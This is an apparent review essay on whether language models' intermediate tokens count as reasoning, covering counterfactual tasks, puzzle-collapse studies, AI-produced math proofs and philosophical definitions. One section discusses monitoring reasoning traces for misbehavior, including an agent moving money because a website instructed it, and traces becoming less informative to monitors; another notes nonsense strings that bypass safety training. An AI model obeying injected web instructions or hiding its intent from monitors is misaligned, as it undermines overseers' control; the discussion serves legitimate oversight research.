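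Wang could accept this, since his preferred hypothesis allows written steps to influence internal states. He also says he would change his mind if experiments using equal compute repeatedly showed that editing the text had more effect than editing the activations. But calling the trace a partial interface understates its role in problems like the five cups, where the model has to write down its progress to follow a long game.

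## Performance on altered, harder and unsolved problems

An older test of language models uses only their answers. If a model merely recombines text it has seen, it should do worse on altered versions of familiar problems, even when the same method still solves them, and it should fail on problems that nobody has solved. Bender and colleagues relied on the first prediction in 2021.

The two predictions aren't equally informative. Accuracy can drop for reasons other than copying, such as the altered problem being harder. But if a model solves a problem that has no solution in its training text, it can't have copied the solution.

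### Base nine and new numbers in old problems

In base nine, 25 + 37 is 63, because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over. Someone who understands carrying only needs to carry at nine instead of ten. A model trained on many base-ten sums may give the base-ten answer, 62.

Wu and colleagues tested models on changes like this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), they used 11 such "counterfactual" tasks and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2. All the models did substantially worse on the altered versions, with or without a chain of thought. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the change. In base nine, for instance, a model should know that 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the altered tasks.

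In most cases the models did better than chance on the altered tasks, so they had learned something that carried over. Their drop in performance shows that practice on the usual version matters a great deal. It would matter for people too, since anyone who grew up with base ten makes more mistakes in base nine. The models tested were also from 2023. Zimmerman and colleagues found that by 2026 Qwen, when it generated a trace, could sometimes apply about 17 invented rules without an error.

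Iman Mirzadeh and others at Apple made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned word problems from GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further, by up to 65%, when they added an irrelevant remark. In one problem about counting kiwis, the remark said that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

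The main objection to the first result is statistical. If a model gets 90% of such problems right in the long run, its score on a set of 100 will typically vary by about three percentage points from chance alone:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

A drop of two or three points from one set to another is therefore weak evidence of memorization, and new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Neither of these explains the large drops caused by the irrelevant remarks, which show that those models were easy to distract. School word problems seldom contain irrelevant numbers, so a model may have learned to use every number it is given.

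### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
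| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

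The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program replayed every move and counted a solution as wrong if any move was illegal.

On the smallest puzzles, models that produced no reasoning trace did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with extended thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but reasoning models began to fail with seven or eight.

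The reasoning models' traces also grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then became shorter near the point of collapse, although most were far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues also extracted the candidate solutions from Claude's traces. For easy puzzles, a correct solution often appeared early and Claude went on to explore wrong ones. A correct solution tended to appear late for medium puzzles and did not appear at all for hard ones.

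When Shojaee and colleagues included a recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics suggested that the models already knew this famous procedure, so seeing it again wouldn't help. The researchers replied that they had found the same with Checker Jumping, which is less well known.

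The Checker Jumping experiment doesn't show that models fail even when they know what to do next, which weakens that reply. The supplied procedure tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

### Long outputs and an impossible river

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written largely with Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment for the models' failures. One of his objections was plainly right. The original tests used a three-person boat for all the larger River Crossing puzzles, which made those with six or more pairs unsolvable, and the models scored zero for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases and pointed out that their models had already failed with three pairs, usually making an illegal move by about the fourth move.

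Lawsen's second objection is that the models ran out of tokens. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 allows for 12 or perhaps 13 disks. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and he concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. He argues that the models stopped early on purpose, and cites one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain some of the short traces, but not the illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first error typically came around move 40 or 50.

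Lawsen then asked several models for a short computer program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000. He ran too few trials for firm statistics. More importantly, the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have reproduced it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make the same point to defend their ban on tools. They also argue that a system unable to follow steps reliably can hardly write complex code, but a model can write a correct loop even if it can't execute a thousand iterations itself.

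Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each new prompt from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress.

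On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable cases. These large puzzles have a simple solution because the boat holds four people, so one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across. With 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, where the models Apple tested had failed. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

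In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus took the Apple results as more evidence that reasoning models can't reliably go beyond their training data. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor example, since it is one of the most written-about puzzles. He has better support in the contrast between puzzles, because the models could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river puzzles of that size are rarer on the web. Gemini's success weakens this evidence, though its training data may have included more such puzzles.

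### Small errors over many moves

A sharp collapse doesn't require a change in how a model works. The formula p^L, which accounted for some of the jumps in scaling curves, applies here too, with p as the chance of getting a move right and L as the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
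| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

This would also explain why the supplied procedure didn't help, because knowing the method doesn't prevent slips in carrying it out.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests the idea with a version of the puzzle in which the model only has to follow a given rule. The prompt asks for the first moves with ten disks and explains how to choose the disk for each move. For move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100, finds that the last 1 is third from the right, and moves the third-smallest disk. The disks are labeled randomly, so a memorized solution is useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, in the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate.

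Two of Apple's findings don't fit the simplest version of this explanation. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same move however many disks there are. Claude's first mistake came after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. And when the researchers had R1 always pick its most probable token, it did slightly worse, scoring zero with eight disks instead of 18.2%, so the mistakes don't come mainly from the random draw of tokens. They may still be slips, but they seem to become more frequent on bigger puzzles.

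If slips cause the failures, catching them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves. With an error rate of one in a thousand moves, a single run would almost certainly have failed. The system instead split the task into single moves and had models vote on each one. This is evidence that the models could apply the rule, though they needed a surrounding program to do so reliably.

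The collapse has also persisted in somewhat newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer traces didn't reliably help. They take sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. But they also give the formula behind the table above, which produces a sudden collapse even when each step is nearly always right, so suddenness can't distinguish pattern matching from reasoning.

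### Open problems in mathematics

Solving an open problem seems to rule out copying only if someone has checked that the problem really is unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the mathematician who runs the list's website replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published solutions that he had missed.

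Within a year the results were much stronger. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test saturated, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Those problems have known answers. In a fixed-budget run by Epoch, AI solved two of 68 Erdős problems that were still open.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal OpenAI system, that it can. Mathematicians interviewed by NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little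 from it.

This result is imperfect evidence against copying. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the problem for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. According to Buckmaster's account, quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that it "did not look up user data", but didn't answer the question about training. OpenAI has since denied using the pair's data or ideas.

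The larger body of evidence came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven, though OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Some mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, which could have skewed the set toward questions it could answer.

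### How much of it has been checked

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Readers depend on experts to check the rest, and experts have had little time to work through hundreds of papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

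OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the two others. OpenAI also revised 14 more. The small number of withdrawals is weak evidence of how many errors there are in total, because most of the results lack a formal check.

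A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the paper claims. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

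In late October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, "exists" in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who first released only the Lean code and then, after criticism, the manuscript. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. He doesn't dispute the Lean code, but says the theorem it proves is less than OpenAI claimed.

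### Copying, recall and learned procedures

Despite these doubts, the Lean-checked results are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only copy or recall. A few of the proofs may turn out to exist in an overlooked paper or a private draft, but it is hard to believe that well over a hundred results in many different fields all do. The Apple puzzles don't count against this conclusion, since a system can find a new proof and still lose its place in a list of 1,023 moves, as a person might.

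The results are weaker evidence about how reliable any single trace is, because a system that makes many attempts and checks them with a program can discard the failures, much as voting did for the million moves. They also don't show whether the trace describes the computation. OpenAI released only summaries of some of the model's reasoning, and a finished proof explains why a theorem is true regardless of how its author found it, since mathematicians also leave dead ends out of their papers.

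New theorems refute the popular idea that a "stochastic parrot" can't produce anything both new and correct, but they don't refute Bender's description, which always allowed for novelty.

Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, offer evidence that language models' answers fall between copying the training text and being independent of it. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how much each document in a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens influenced particular answers to factual and simple mathematical reasoning questions.

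For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question, as we would expect if they were retrieving answers. For reasoning questions, a document that influenced the answer to one question often had a similar influence on answers to others of the same type, even though the numbers differed. Many of the most influential documents showed a method, using a formula or code. So on reasoning questions, the models drew on their training text more for methods than for answers.

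This fits much of the behavior described above. The web contains far more worked examples in base ten than in base nine, so a model that learns procedures from text should be better at base ten but still have some ability in base nine. It would also explain how a model could prove something new, by applying known techniques where nobody had tried them, as mathematicians often do. But the tasks that Ruis and colleagues studied were simple, and their sample covered only a small part of such models' training data. Their experiment can't show whether a model that writes a 166-page proof depends on its training text in the same way.

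## What it takes for intermediate tokens to count as reasoning

Whether intermediate tokens count as reasoning depends on the definition, and people in this dispute use at least three. By a functional standard, the tokens are reasoning if they help a system get from premises to conclusions in many different cases. By a logical standard, they are reasoning if they and the prompt together lead to the answer by valid steps. By a social standard, reasoning means giving reasons that others can hold you to. A computer can check a proof in Lean without anyone choosing among these definitions.

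### What each standard requires

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reasoning functionally, as breaking down a complex problem, applying logical rules and reaching a correct conclusion. *Language and Thought* (2025) instead requires a system to go beyond memorization and regularly make reasonably good inferences in many of the areas where people do. It argues that language models such as GPT-4 meet this requirement and that no other AI systems do. Requiring success in many areas rules out a pocket calculator. The best argument for a functional standard is that we already credit strangers with inferences without inspecting their brains.

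These definitions apply to whole systems, however, and a model could satisfy them while writing a trace that contributed nothing. To extend the standard to the tokens, researchers also have to show that the system does worse without them.

Some sceptics think good answers are not enough to show that a model reasons. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model often writes "fire" after "smoke" because the two words occur together in its training text, not because it understands causes. This explanation is plausible for smoke and fire but much less so for a new theorem. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit what a transformer computes. It describes the transformer as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next state. But this description doesn't specify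 how the network arrives at the probabilities. We could also list the probability of every answer a student might give on an exam, and she might still have reasoned her way to the one she gave.

Kambhampati and colleagues use the logical standard. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require a theory of minds. If the premises are true and every step is valid, the conclusion is true, no matter who or what wrote the steps. But the standard handles invalid reasoning poorly. A student who forgets to carry a 1 has still reasoned, though badly. A doctor who infers an illness from its symptoms has also reasoned, even though her conclusion doesn't strictly follow, since something else could have caused the symptoms.

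*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses the philosopher Paul Boghossian's view that a person who infers one thing from another must take the first to support the second. Boghossian connects this requirement with our responsibility for reasoning poorly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that only some inferences involve such an explicit attitude, and that a rule built into the mind's architecture can guide others directly. If they are right, researchers could look for such rules inside a language model.

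The social standard comes from the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) quotes a passage in which Sellars says that to credit someone with knowledge is to place them in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment, and speakers keep track of what they and others are committed to and entitled to say. An accountant who calls a dinner a business expense, for example, has to defend or withdraw the claim if a tax inspector challenges it. The best argument for this standard is that it explains why a reason is more than a sentence that happens to come before a conclusion.

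*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies Brandom's view to language models and concludes that they only propose moves in this practice, while people decide what those moves are worth. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) accepts that a program might learn to justify its answers when challenged, but doubts that commitment can exist without people. No improvement in a model's abilities would refute this view, a point Manheim made about the social version of the parrot claim. The standard also seems too strict for private thought. A hiker who works out the way home is reasoning even if nobody asks her about it, although a defender of the view could reply that she could answer if somebody did.

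### Four charges against the words "reasoning trace"

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling intermediate tokens reasoning or thinking is wishful, has little evidence to support it, gives users false confidence, and may lead researchers in fruitless directions.

The charge of wishful thinking concerns the resemblance between intermediate tokens and human reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model that writes "hmm" or "wait" may only be imitating cultural routines in its training data, and they are right that the resemblance doesn't prove the model is reasoning.

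To argue that evidence is lacking, they rely mostly on experiments such as their own with swapped maze traces. They also cite Dualformer, a network that became more accurate when steps were arbitrarily removed from its training traces. They say that removing steps this way destroys any meaning the traces had, but this goes too far, because the remaining steps were still about the right problem.

They add that no theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the answer, except that the tokens change the probabilities of what comes next. But the question in the prompt also affects the answer only by changing those probabilities, and nobody concludes its meaning is irrelevant. For problems like the five cups, there is a theory of why the content of the trace matters, though it doesn't require the content to be readable.

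The charge about fruitless research partly concerns the length of traces. DeepSeek took R1-Zero's growing traces as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that DeepSeek's method spreads the reward for the final answer evenly over the tokens, which itself encourages longer traces. For example, if training divides a fixed penalty for a wrong answer among all its tokens, each token in a longer answer gets a smaller penalty. They also criticize researchers who called a network "more optimal" than the A* search algorithm because it wrote shorter traces. Shorter traces would mean a more efficient search if the network used them to find the path, but the experiments with swapped traces show that we can't assume this.

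Their conclusion is more limited than these criticisms suggest. They object only to telling end users that raw traces can be read for meaning, and they exempt research into how the tokens help the model. They also exempt tool calls, such as an instruction to run a program, because outside software has to be able to interpret them. They leave open the possibility that a trace is meaningful and deny only that it has to be.

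The maze experiments support that conclusion well. The paper also suggests that any readable meaning might be a coincidence, left over from explanations in the training data. This is harder to accept for the model that caught its own mistake about the base-16 number, because the simplest explanation is that it used the numbers for their mathematical values.

### Did users trust wrong answers more?

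Kambhampati and colleagues support the charge of false confidence with a study by members of their own group, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The researchers recruited high-school graduates to judge R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answer.

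| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The table doesn't support the position paper's claim that traces and summaries raised trust regardless of correctness and that users became more likely to accept wrong answers. Traces made people accept more right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so their judgments improved overall. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and a four-point difference means little with about 100 such judgments per group.

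Participants' ratings of the traces are better evidence of false confidence. When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. This suggests that traces that seemed clear made people less critical, although the clearer traces might have come from different kinds of problems.

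A larger experiment also found that people trusted a model too much when they saw its reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide whom to hire with advice from Google's Gemini. In the second half, participants also saw a personality score for each candidate, which they knew the AI didn't have. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only the message "AI is thinking", and 81.7% when they saw a long version of its reasoning. The personality scores raised their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning but only 15.0 points with it.

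Neither study tested the objection to the word "reasoning", because neither varied how it described the text to participants. In the hiring experiment, even the group shown no reasoning was told that the AI was "thinking".

### Traces as learned additions to the prompt

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest another way to think about intermediate tokens, which they call speculative. For a task T, there may be some text PA, for "prompt augmentation", that makes the model more likely to solve it:

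P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

LLM(x) is what the model writes when given x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. The left side is the probability of success with the added text and the right side is the probability without it. Training then has to find a function that produces a useful addition for each task:

PA = f(T, LLM)

A reasoning model learns this function itself and writes the addition before its answer. The formula doesn't require the addition to make sense to a person. Strings of apparent nonsense can make a model produce output that its safety training was meant to prevent, so unreadable text can change what a model does.

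It is useful to describe intermediate tokens as text added to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely, but this description is compatible with the view that the tokens are reasoning. If the task is 17 × 23, writing 340 and 51 raises the chance of writing 391, and it may do so because those are the correct partial products. If only the right numbers help, the added text works because it is a calculation.

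### "Simulated reasoning is reasoning"

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) defends the opposite position. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be purely a matter of behavior. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, tries out a line of thought, uses what it has written and corrects itself. They count this imitation as a form of reasoning if it produces new information.

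Simulated reasoning could be real reasoning, since a simulated addition gives a real sum, even though a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Kempt and Lavie also point out that children learn to reason partly by copying others, and that adults often use rules of thumb without knowing why they work. They don't claim that models reason just as people do. They think models lack common sense and a connection to the world, which makes their reasoning brittle, so one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

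They think "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of early language models but should now be dropped, because a parrot doesn't learn from its own utterances and a reasoning model can. They also say the phrase implies that being different from people means being worse, and that it may lead the public to underestimate what models can do and the risks they pose. The first reason is a factual one, but the worry about the public could be justified even if the phrase were accurate.

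Kempt and Lavie's argument is weak because it starts by inferring reasoning from how the process looks, which Kambhampati and colleagues warn against. A maze solver trained on swapped traces also appears to search for a path. To meet Kempt and Lavie's own definition, a model has to gain something from what it wrote, and researchers must test that by changing the text. Kempt and Lavie have a good case when such edits change the answer, but otherwise the model has only imitated the appearance of reasoning.

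### Whether readable traces are worth preserving

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for keeping traces readable so that monitors can check them for signs of misbehavior. They don't claim that traces are complete, but they expect them to be informative because models need to write out long serial calculations and tend to write out their thinking even when they don't need to. Models have learned to use language much as people do, though they could in principle give words private meanings.

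Both sides start from the observation that training usually rewards only the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that nothing therefore guarantees a correct trace. Korbak and colleagues argue that nothing pushes the model to make its trace look harmless, so the trace may reveal what the model would hide in its final answer. These claims are compatible, because a trace can contain arithmetic errors and still reveal a harmful intention.

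Kambhampati and colleagues would rather check the solution than trust the trace. That works for a path through a maze, but less well for an AI agent that moves money, because a transfer may look normal even when the agent's reason for making it is the problem. In one of Korbak and colleagues' examples, the trace read "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor who sees this learns something important, even if the trace leaves out most of what happened in the network.

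Korbak and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if developers train traces to look good, use much more reinforcement learning, or build models that work in vectors instead of words. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces were less informative to monitors, which suggests the concern was reasonable. Korbak and colleagues also decline to recommend showing traces to users, since complaints might push developers to make the traces look safe. So, like Kambhampati and colleagues, they don't want developers to train traces to please readers. But Kambhampati and colleagues would let models use whatever tokens give the best answers, readable or not, while Korbak and colleagues would have developers weigh any gain against the loss of oversight.

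### People misreport their reasons too

If an unfaithful trace showed that a model wasn't reasoning, the same test might show that people aren't reasoning either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware that something influenced their response, and when asked to explain it, they infer a plausible cause instead of observing the real one. Researchers plant hints in prompts to test whether models likewise fail to report what influenced their answers.

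Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports in a dispute with Nisbett and Wilson. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats this dispute as typical of the polarized positions on introspection. Ericsson and Simon gave more credit to people who think aloud during a task than to people who explain themselves afterward. The distinction matters for models too, because intermediate tokens are more like thinking aloud, while Claude's claim to have carried the 1 was an explanation given afterward.

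Palod and colleagues' participants also found a plausible argument more helpful than the actual trace. In 56.5% of cases, they said R1's trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The figure was 83.0% for the one-sided argument, even though a different model had written it after seeing the answer. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), from the same group, reported that people found correct traces generated by a program easier to follow than R1's, although R1's were better for training other models.

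The human evidence undermines the argument that a model can't be reasoning because it misreports how it got its answer. By that argument, people often wouldn't be reasoning either. But this evidence doesn't support the claim that models reason, because a person who misreports why they made a choice may have made it by reasoning, by habit or by accident. We have other grounds for thinking that people reason, and we would need separate grounds for thinking that a model does.

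### Four cases

The standards disagree most clearly when we apply them to particular traces. The table covers the written or internal steps, not whether the whole system can reason.

| Case | Functional standard | Logical standard | Social standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person multiplying on scratch paper | Yes | Yes, if the lines are correct | Yes |
| A maze solver trained on swapped traces | Unknown | No | No |
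| A model that settled its answer, then wrote a valid derivation | No | Yes | Only if someone answers for it |
| A model whose steps are vectors | Yes, on some tasks | Unknown until someone decodes them | No |

The scratch paper passes the test easily, but it also shows that the question is ambiguous. The paper holds part of the person's reasoning, though nobody would say that the paper itself reasons. Intermediate tokens could likewise be part of a model's reasoning without being all of it, which is compatible with Wang's view that most of the reasoning happens in the network's internal states.

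The maze solver fails the logical standard because its trace describes a different maze. Whether it meets the functional standard depends on whether it needs to write the trace to solve the maze or only learned from such traces during training. Either way, the whole system may count as reasoning about mazes if it solves enough new ones.

In nearly the reverse case, a model settles its answer early. When it works out five students' speeds correctly after it has already identified the fastest, its trace is a valid argument that played no part in finding the answer. Similarly, a judge may decide a case on instinct and then write an opinion, and an appeals court will examine the opinion rather than how she reached her decision. By the social standard, her opinion counts as reasoning because she is answerable for it, while the model's trace would count only if a person or company took responsibility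 for the argument.

Coconut's vectors are useful on at least some tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues welcome such methods, since they don't think the steps need to be readable. But their logical standard requires steps that someone can follow, and nobody can check a list of numbers for validity without first working out what it represents. If researchers decoded the vectors and found a valid search, the steps would meet the standard, even though the model had not changed.

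### Which disagreements are about the word

Some disagreements about whether a trace is reasoning would remain even if researchers had measured everything about it, including how changing each line affects the answer, when the answer formed, and whether every step is valid. Those disagreements are about the word "reasoning". For example, two people can accept every measurement of the valid but late calculation of the students' speeds and still disagree, because one uses the logical standard and calls it reasoning while the other uses the functional standard and doesn't. More knowledge of the network also won't settle whether a model meets the demand for accountability, because that depends on how people treat the model.

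The right experiments would settle other disagreements. For example, making the maze solver answer without writing a trace would show whether it needs its swapped traces. Korbak and colleagues and their critics disagree about how much a monitor gains from reading traces. Researchers can measure that gain by giving one monitor the traces and another only the actions, and can test whether the gain shrinks as developers train models further.

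Kambhampati and colleagues may be right that calling a trace "reasoning" makes people trust it too much. Researchers could test this by showing the same traces to two groups, telling one that they are "reasoning" and the other that they are "intermediate tokens", and comparing how many wrong answers each group accepts.
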